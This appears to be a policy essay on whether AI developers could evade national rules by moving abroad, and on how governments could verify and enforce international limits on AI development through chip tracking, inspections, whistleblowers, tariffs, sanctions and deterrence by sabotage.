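A gambling website can evade a country's rules much more easily than a company that sells cars, because customs officers can stop cars at the port. Google Books is a closer parallel to AI. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" defence, and then offered the service to Europeans. Because copyright law is territorial, Google escaped liability in the European Union for copying that might have been illegal there.

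An AI company could train a model in one country and sell it in another. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with European copyright law. Lancieri and colleagues say it is an open question whether that law covers training done outside the EU, which gives companies a reason to train there.

Governments can close such gaps. An American appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand emails stored in a European data centre to the FBI. In 2018 Congress responded with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data covered by a warrant wherever they keep it.

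A little algebra shows when evasion pays. Suppose complying costs a company *K* and moving costs *M*. If the company moves, there is a probability *q* that the government extends its reach and the company has to pay *K* anyway. Moving is cheaper only if *M* + *qK* is less than *K*, or

*M* < (1 − *q*)*K*.

If complying costs $1 billion and moving costs $300 million, a company should move only if it thinks the chance of a government response is below 70 percent. That may be why evasion is fairly rare, even among companies that sell digital products. But the cost of complying depends on the rule. A ban on training the next model might cost a frontier company $50 billion in lost business, which would make the same move worth trying even with a 99 percent chance of failure. So even if companies accept safety tests, a government can't assume they would accept a halt.

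### When the host takes a share

In the global version of the game, companies can also influence the rules abroad. With the figures above and a 20 percent chance of a response, moving saves the company $500 million on average. The company can share this saving with a host country through jobs, taxes and investment, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules loose.

Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example. It offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU. As more of them came, they brought well-paid jobs and exports, which gave Ireland more reason to please them. Much of the harm fell on other EU countries, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands came under pressure to match Ireland's terms.

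The same incentive could apply to dangerous AI. A country with a thousandth of the world's people would suffer about a thousandth of any harm spread evenly across the world, but it could keep all the taxes from the developers it hosted. Extinction, however, would kill everyone in that country too, so a country that expected this danger might refuse to host the developers even without a treaty, as Grace argued about builders.

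The global game can also end in four ways. Countries can accept different local rules, agree on common ones, or split the market by insisting on incompatible rules, or companies can adopt one large market's rules everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues expect the AI market to split, with occasional, brief cooperation, because governments care too much about leading in AI to accept another country's rules. They think a consensus that AI threatens humanity might change that.

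### What a host has to supply

Advocates of looser rules often compare AI with shipping. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI* reports that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now register over half of the world's merchant shipping capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50 percent in the 1950s to 0.57 percent today. It warns that licensing AI could drive developers away in the same way.

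The comparison with shipping works for a company's legal address but badly for a training site. A ship can fly Panama's flag without ever going there, whereas a host for frontier AI needs chips, electricity, money, skilled staff, physical security and a way to reach customers. Even shipowners haven't escaped regulation entirely, since the ports where they unload can inspect and detain foreign ships.

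The Gulf states come closest to having everything on the list. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The campus's first big project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster built by the Emirati company G42 with American partners. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes similar but smaller plans in Saudi Arabia, including a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced with the state-backed company Humain.

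All of these plans depend on American chips, and until recently each shipment required American permission. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 to both Humain and G42. Humain's latest plan is for about 27,000 chips drawing up to 84 megawatts. At that ratio, a 1-gigawatt cluster would hold about 320,000 chips.

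Washington has since loosened its controls on chip exports to the UAE. On July 10 it let the Emirati government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and the local operations of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran. Critics of exports to G42 had worried that the company might serve Chinese customers, and a former department official told Freifeld that there would now be no room for that debate inside the administration.

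The permission makes the UAE a better host, but the American government can take it back. A host that lost its supply of new chips would fall behind the frontier within a few years, though it could still do a lot with the chips it already had. The UAE also has over $1 trillion invested in the United States, and most of the approved companies are American. An Emirati government that sheltered a developer from American rules would risk all of that. If the United States were itself the permissive country, however, these ties would not help a stricter Europe.

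In November the American position became harder to predict. On the 16th the administration restricted remote access to advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from training models on rented American hardware. Four days later Trump said that American companies building AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax" (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials. Supporters of tighter chip controls in Congress were trying to attach several bills to the annual defence law. After Jensen Huang left Nvidia that month, one analyst told Hancock that the company would probably honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to how customers used the chips.

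Security is another weakness because the Gulf states are close to Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region hadn't changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though a supplier has an interest in sounding confident.

Smaller candidate countries lack more of what developers need. Human Progress recommends Singapore, Estonia and El Salvador as well as the UAE. But Estonia belongs to the EU, so the AI Act applies there. El Salvador's main attraction is that it doesn't tax technology companies, but developers would also need a gigawatt of electricity.

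| Possible host | What it offers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Money, energy, low taxes, a very large planned campus | American chips and continued American consent |
| Saudi Arabia | Money, energy, several planned sites | American chips, without the UAE's favoured export status |
| Singapore | Good courts, universities, access to Asian markets | Imported chips; little spare land or power |
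| Estonia | Online incorporation, no tax on reinvested profits | EU law |
| El Salvador | Almost no tax on technology companies | Outsiders for chips, money and most specialists |
| Special economic zones | Lighter company law and taxes | The country around them |

A special economic zone is an area where a government applies lighter rules than in the rest of the country. The UAE has many, and they make it quick to set up a company. The most autonomous zones write much of their own commercial law. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known example, and it has attracted experimental medical companies. But Honduras repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the country's supreme court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024. A developer planning to spend billions of dollars on a data centre would want more assurance that the rules will last. A zone also has no foreign policy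 of its own, so it can get chips only if the surrounding country can.

### Data centres at sea and in orbit

Some people hope to operate without a host country. The earliest attempt was HavenCo, which opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime sea fort off the English coast whose owners claim it as an independent country. It offered to store data beyond the reach of any government. It attracted few customers, many of them gambling sites, and was offline by 2008. Governments could still reach its customers through their bank accounts and offices on land.

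Engineers have put working data centres under water. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off the Scottish islands of Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and in June China opened one off Shanghai. Both sites are in national waters, where national rules still apply. Data centres in orbit are less developed. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip in November 2025, and several technology executives have proposed putting much more computing in space. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, casts doubt on whether either the sea or space can soon provide the enormous capacity that AI companies want.

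Even a data centre in orbit would be subject to some country's laws. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A permissive country could register the satellites, but the company would still need chips, rockets and ground stations.

Americans' opposition to having data centres near them does give companies a real reason to build abroad, according to AGSI. In one poll, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Companies looking at the Gulf for this reason want land and power more than they want to escape AI rules. But once the clusters are there, a company that later wanted looser rules would find it cheaper to move its training, because much of *M* would already be paid.

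### How much industry has moved before

When rules stop an activity in one place, *leakage* is the share of it that reappears elsewhere. Economists have measured leakage best for pollution, where people have long feared that strict rules would drive factories to "pollution havens."

Some factories do move when environmental rules tighten. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, compared American multinationals affected by tighter clean-air rules with those that weren't. The rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and foreign output by 9 percent. Contrary to the simplest version of the fear, heavily regulated companies didn't favour poor countries for this new investment. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico. In the twenty industries hit hardest by regulation,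 rising regulatory costs accounted for an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade.

The effect was large for those twenty industries, but most industries have much smaller pollution costs. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed this literature and found that environmental rules affect trade and where companies put factories, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production and fall mostly on a few industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily.

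Studies of climate policy have estimated leakage directly. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared twelve economic models, which predicted that between 5 and 19 percent of the emissions that rich countries cut would reappear elsewhere, with an average of 12 percent. Charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods reduced the predicted average to 8 percent. Using past trade data, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol raised the carbon embodied in countries' imports from those without targets by about 8 percent.

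Companies respond very differently to taxes. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shift more than a third of their foreign profits to tax havens. Profits can move that easily because accountants only have to change which subsidiary reports them, while the factories and staff stay where they are.

Some parts of an AI business are easier to move abroad than others. A company can change its legal address with paperwork and copy a model's weights abroad in hours, much as it can shift profits. A training cluster is harder to move, like a steelworks, because it needs a site, a power supply and years of investment. Companies should therefore find it much easier to avoid rules on who owns a model or where it is kept than rules on large training runs.

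The 12 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to AI, though. Environmental rules usually cost a small percentage of a company's revenue, and a halt to training would cost far more. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, so a climate policy with 12 percent leakage still achieves 88 percent of its aim. That proportion wouldn't hold for AI if one system is enough to endanger everyone.

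### What AI companies have done so far

Several AI companies have kept products out of a market because of its rules. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Apple and Meta both declined to release their latest AI models in Europe, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment." In 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy after the privacy regulator objected, and turned it back on about four weeks later with changes. These companies withdrew their products rather than evading the rules. Withdrawal protects Europeans from a product's local harms, but the companies went on developing their models in America as before.

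On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two most powerful models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this was the only way to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such orders could also affect any company whose software automatically sends requests to a controlled model.

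Austria's digital minister, Alexander Pröll, responded to the US restrictions by writing to the European Commission, suggesting that the EU host Anthropic and offering "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company." According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he didn't explain how the move could happen. The United States had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely, including by giving the government new models to test before their release, as Bove describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

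This was a strong test of whether a company would leave. The American government had just removed Anthropic's best products from the market without a public process, and a member government of a rich region with 450 million people was asking the company to come. Anthropic negotiated instead. Eighteen days is too short to move a frontier laboratory, and a ban lasting years might have ended differently. But the business consultant Dan Toma argues in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026) that a move would have achieved little, because Anthropic would still have needed American chips and cloud companies, and the American government needs to control only one essential input to keep its influence.

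In October, an Amazon executive said that regulation, a shortage of funding and skills gaps were leading European start-ups to consider relocating (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus*). Amazon sells cloud services to start-ups, and the executive's warning doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of funding. A month earlier, the German start-up Langdock had paid millions to move its parent company from the United States to Germany (Euronews, 2026, *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US*). Langdock wants to become a "European hyperscaler," so its customers may value a European base.

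None of these cases involves a frontier developer moving its training to escape safety rules. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators, but no government has yet imposed rules harsh enough to make moving worthwhile.

### Using the market as leverage

A government can regulate the AI systems sold in its market rather than where they are developed. The EU's AI Act does this by covering companies anywhere in the world whose systems affect the EU market. A company therefore gains little by moving to a more permissive country unless it also gives up European sales.

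A rule like this can lead companies to change their products even where the law doesn't apply. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*. When the EU required phones to use USB-C chargers, Apple could have kept its own connector elsewhere, but it switched iPhones to USB-C worldwide because making one version was simpler.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined whether the EU's AI Act would spread beyond the EU. Rules are more likely to spread when the market is large, the regulator is competent and strict, customers can't easily buy elsewhere, and separate versions of a product are expensive to make. Siegmann and Anderljung expected at least parts of the Act to spread, especially through large American companies whose products it classes as high-risk.

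The last of those conditions depends on what a rule requires. A company can show a warning label only to Europeans at almost no cost, but it can't train a frontier model carefully for Europe and carelessly for everyone else without paying for two training runs. Rules about how companies build models should therefore spread further than rules about how they present them, provided the companies don't withdraw from Europe. A company will withdraw if complying everywhere costs more than its European profits.

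Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU can set AI rules for the world, because other governments won't let it. The United States didn't care when the EU decided which charger iPhones must use, but it does care how American companies develop AI. Toma adds that Europe has customers but little of the computing infrastructure. These objections apply mostly to the EU acting alone. The United States has a huge market and controls most of the chips, so an American rule would be much harder to escape.

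### Certifying countries and penalising outsiders

Rules on individual companies do not stop a country from inviting others to move there. Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose certifying countries instead. A new international organisation would check whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

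Aviation already has something similar. The United States rates other governments' oversight of their airlines, and airlines from a country with a poor rating can't add flights to the United States. Certification would change the incentives that Ireland faced, because a country that attracted one reckless AI company would put all of its exporters at risk. The weak point is tracing, because an inspector can see which airline owns a plane but can't tell by looking at a car whether engineers designed it with help from an uncertified model.

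A uniform tariff is a simpler penalty that doesn't require tracing anything. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price impose one on all imports from countries without such a price. He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club did much more than its members would have done separately. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, many regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff, because joining cost them more than the penalty did.

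In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett explained why voluntary treaties do so badly. In a simple version of his argument, there are 100 identical countries. Restraint costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1, so no country gains by acting alone. If three countries sign a treaty, each gets 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. None of them leaves, because the other two would then lose by continuing and would stop, and the country that left would lose its 0.5. But a fourth country would get only 1.5 by joining, and it gets 3 by staying out. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although each country would get 97.5 if all 100 joined. Governments can attract more members by asking less of each.

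A *minimum-participation rule* is meant to solve this by keeping a treaty from taking effect until enough countries join. If the example required 90 members, each would gain 87.5, and a country that left would in theory end the treaty and lose that gain. But the threat of ending the treaty isn't fully believable, because the other 89 would still be better off continuing without the country that left. Such rules therefore work better for starting a treaty than for holding it together. The Montreal Protocol couldn't take effect until 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the restricted chemicals had joined, but it relied on trade restrictions to keep countries in.

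AI differs from Barrett's example because most of its development happens in two countries. If a treaty took effect once its members held 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, the United States and China could bring it into force almost by themselves, but neither could do so without the other. They would still need a way to get other countries to join. Suppose a small state exports $100 billion of goods a year to the treaty's members. A 5 percent tariff would cost it at most about $5 billion a year. That would outweigh the $2 billion a year in taxes and jobs it might gain from hosting a developer, but not the prospect of the developer's AI making it one of the richest countries on earth. That prospect would be much less realistic if members also refused to sell it chips, which is the penalty Scher and colleagues' draft treaty relies on.

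### Developers who don't need customers

A government can't use market access to influence a developer who isn't selling anything. A state that builds AI for its army or intelligence service doesn't need European customers, and the AI Act excludes military and national security uses anyway. Nor does a developer need European customers if it expects a powerful system to bring political control or to earn money by trading on financial markets.

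A developer who gives a model away poses a different problem, because there are no sales to block and punishing the developer doesn't bring back the published weights. Regulators can forbid hospitals and banks from using an unapproved model, and most will obey, but criminals won't. Most of the strongest open-weight models, though, come from companies that also sell other things. Amazon published Ergo and has a large business in Europe, so a European government could penalize it for releasing a dangerous model. That government would have far less influence over a wealthy donor or another government that deliberately released one.

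Chip controls reach some militaries and philanthropists, because they need the same hardware as companies. But the controls work only on chips that a developer hasn't bought yet. A government that already has enough chips and doesn't want to sell its models has little to fear from tariffs or lost customers. Other countries would have to find its project and either bargain with the government or stop the project by force.

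## Whether secret or defiant projects can be found and stopped

A holdout operates openly, so stopping it depends on whether other governments can persuade it to change course or take away its means to continue. A covert project has to be found first, and the hardest kind to deal with is one that a powerful state protects.

### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Under this scheme, the owner of a large cluster declares its chips and the work they did. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place as described and followed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that nobody has a hidden cluster.

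A developer that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden cluster only 10 percent of the time, the developer will hide a cluster and be caught about 10 percent of the time. Spending more on inspecting known data centres would not raise that figure.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that could each do all four jobs: security features inside AI chips, taps on the links between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They treat satellite photographs only as a supplement. Photographs can reveal a lot about a site that nobody is hiding, as Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger showed, but a determined state could probably defeat them.

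### Counting and locating chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and a search for large buildings could miss many small sites working together as one large one.

Rough counts of AI chips already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates of how many chips companies have sold, drawn from financial reports and other disclosures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds estimates of who owns them. A government that could demand the sales records themselves would get more accurate counts.

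Someone then has to compare the records with the machines. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and the comparison could not show where they had gone. This month, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment alleging that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

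Chips could also report where they are. A server with a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. The method also relies on the digital key that identifies the chip staying secret.

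*Tracking AI Chips*, a September report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this kind of timing the best option if inspectors follow up the leads it produces. The cost would be significant but feasible, and CSET warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start without it by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

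Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would require a tracking mechanism on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment. It already sells a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres, and the tool could indicate which country a chip is in.

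In December, negotiators put language from the Chip Security Act into the draft of the annual defence law, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The details could still make the act weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March accepts "periodic" inspections as one mechanism, although inspections work best when they are random or come at very short notice. That version also gave the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman has no legal training, but both points are easy to confirm from the wording.

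### How many chips have gone missing

Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and these are the main estimates of how many have arrived anyway:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
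| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

In *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), the Washington think tank CNAS gave a looser range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips. Part of its evidence was 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

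Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for allegations that might be false, chips that never arrived and cases that nobody noticed. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each might sell. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent. Two cases, one of them Megaspeed's, account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented chips, so the total would change a lot if either allegation proved wrong.

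The three estimates in the table share much of their method, so they don't independently confirm one another. ChinaTalk's began from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's count of sellers also follows CNAS. Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, could document only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records.

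None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that is mostly legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

A covert project wouldn't need many of these chips. If one percent of Epoch AI's central estimate, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, ended up in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six months. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. So export controls have failed to keep dangerous quantities of chips away from a great power that wants them.

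Enforcement would probably work better than that record suggests under an agreement that China had joined. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, so Chinese police had no reason to look for them. Smugglers would have a harder time if the Chinese and US governments were both trying to catch them.

### Checking what a chip is doing

Inspectors who find a data centre can't tell from that alone whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The most direct solution is for the chips to keep records. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests privately. A chip could also sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model, and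 a limited version of this exists.

Baker and colleagues don't think current chips are secure enough to settle a dispute between rival governments. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security. Flaws in a chip's physical design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this, because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to chips already in use. Taps could record a sample of the data passing between chips, and power meters could show whether the declared work explains all the electricity used. Inspectors could also re-run randomly chosen pieces of a training run on computers that both sides trust. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the pieces and inspectors re-ran 50, they would have a 92 percent chance of picking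 at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But the developer might make a false result look right, so inspectors would need further tests, some of which researchers haven't invented yet. Precise monitoring might also require a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option that limits what a cluster can do. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to carry users' questions and the model's answers, but far too slow for the chips to share a training run efficiently with other clusters. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to read the company's code.

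### Insiders and inspectors

A large AI project needs many people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting an illegal project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 76 percent, compared with 14 percent for a project of 30 people.

The 0.5 percent is an invented figure, and the real one would vary enormously between countries. The Soviet biological weapons programme accumulated about 76,000 person-years of work before a defector revealed much about it. At that rate, a project with 287 people would have less than a 0.5 percent chance of exposure each year.

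Governments can encourage more insiders to report secret projects. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers who don't come forward. Scher suggests lie detectors as a further screen, but scientists have not established that they work reliably.

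National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. A country with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other, since the United States and China would each be eager to expose the other's cheating. That country would have less protection if the two chose to overlook each other's violations.

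Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with limits on AI research, as opposed to training. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that inspectors know about, five cover the use of declared chips, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Research is harder to police because it takes less equipment. About half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

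Ideas that work on eight chips often fail on eight thousand, so a secret research group eventually needs a large cluster to test and use its results. If inspectors review the code for all large training runs, they may notice an unpublished method. These reviews wouldn't catch a project with its own large secret cluster, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

The methods are at very different stages:

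| Method | Exists now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, ownership and customs records | Public estimates; customs databases | A complete register of chips and owners |
| Satellite photographs | In routine use on known sites | A reliable way to find hidden sites |
| Inspections | Checks by sellers; nuclear and chemical inspectorates | An AI inspectorate with a right of entry |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Long used in other fields | Programmes that cover an AI agreement |
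| Location reporting by chips | Monitoring software; methods ready for trials | A legal requirement and secure chips |
| Records kept inside chips | Limited products and pilots | Security against rival governments |
| Network taps and power sensors | Some components | Working systems at full scale |
| Automatic review of code | AI tools that look for bugs | Tools that rival governments trust to find banned research |

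The methods now ready for finding secret projects depend mostly on people who know about them. These methods will weaken as AI takes over research, though construction workers, electricians and managers would still know something about a project.

### Combining several checks

Weak detection methods can be useful together. Suppose that each year a covert project has a 30 percent chance of being detected by intelligence agencies, a 20 percent chance by whistleblowers and a 20 percent chance by inspections, all independent of one another. The chance that all three miss it in the first year is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, so the chance of catching it is 55 percent. If nothing changes, that rises to 80 percent after two years and 91 percent after three. A project that needs only six months has a 33 percent chance of being caught, so rules that slow covert work also make it more likely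 to be caught.

The checks may not be independent. A security service that frightens potential whistleblowers can also coach staff for interviews and keep spies away. Suppose half of all covert projects are so well guarded that no check can find them, while for the careless half the three chances are 60, 40 and 40 percent. The averages are still 30, 20 and 20 percent, but the combined chance in the first year falls to 43 percent, and it can never rise above 50 percent however long inspectors look. Adding a check that fails for a different reason would help more than adding another of the same kind.

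False alarms are the other difficulty. If one of 1,000 suspicious sites is a covert project, a check that flags 55 percent of real projects and 2 percent of innocent sites would raise about 20 false alarms, so a flagged site would have less than a 3 percent chance of being the covert project. That chance would rise to 43 percent if a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged the site, and to 95 percent if a third did.

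An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation rather than a punishment. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the site, demanding closer monitoring, pausing the cluster and imposing partial penalties. Inspectors need access to the site for this to work. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse, but no government has ever used this right.

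### From pressure to force

Diplomacy is the easiest way to stop a project, especially when the government hosting it is not committed to it. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had set up a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). But a government can agree to such a request more quickly than it can control its ports, as the gap in Malaysia's customs records shows.

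Refusing to sell chips to a holdout country works best while other countries keep buying them. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that starts with 1 percent of it and can't buy more chips will have 0.16 percent after two years. But if the other countries have halted, the holdout can keep training on the chips it has without falling behind, and better methods will make those chips more useful.

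Sanctions add a cost to whatever the holdout loses in chips. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases since the First World War. For a covert project, the penalty that deters depends on the chance of detection. If the project is worth *G* to its owner, the chance of catching it in time is *q*, and a project that is caught loses its value, then the penalty *P* deters only if

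*P* > *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Deterring a project worth $10 billion takes a penalty of a little over $8 billion when *q* is 55 percent and $90 billion when *q* is 10 percent. A ruler who expects to control a superintelligence may value it at more than any sanction could take away.

Sabotage and force can damage a project without its owner's consent, but the owner may rebuild. In about 2009 and 2010, malware usually attributed to the United States and Israel wrecked roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and carried on. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret nuclear programme.

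Destroying a data centre could likewise delay a project without ending it. Rebuilding might take from four months, the fastest time so far, to the 20 months it took to build Horinger's first building. The delay would be much longer if the owner couldn't replace the chips. A strike after training might achieve nothing, because copies of the weights could be anywhere.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

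Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would make actual sabotage unnecessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one great power made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would deter any power from trying.

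The response would escalate in steps, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to make the steps clear to one another, build data centres away from cities and become more open about their projects. They also propose controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

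Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who studies AI policy, objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Nobody could miss a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually and mostly in private, so a government might not know when a rival's progress called for sabotage or whether sabotage would stop it. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, warned in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government could miss a rival's real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one.

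Deterrence can work without certainty. A 20 percent chance of losing a $50 billion data centre is an expected loss of $10 billion, which might be enough to make a company or a finance ministry hesitate. But the critics are right to worry about mistakes, because a government that attacked a site on the basis of a single flag like the one in the example above would hit an innocent site more than 97 percent of the time.

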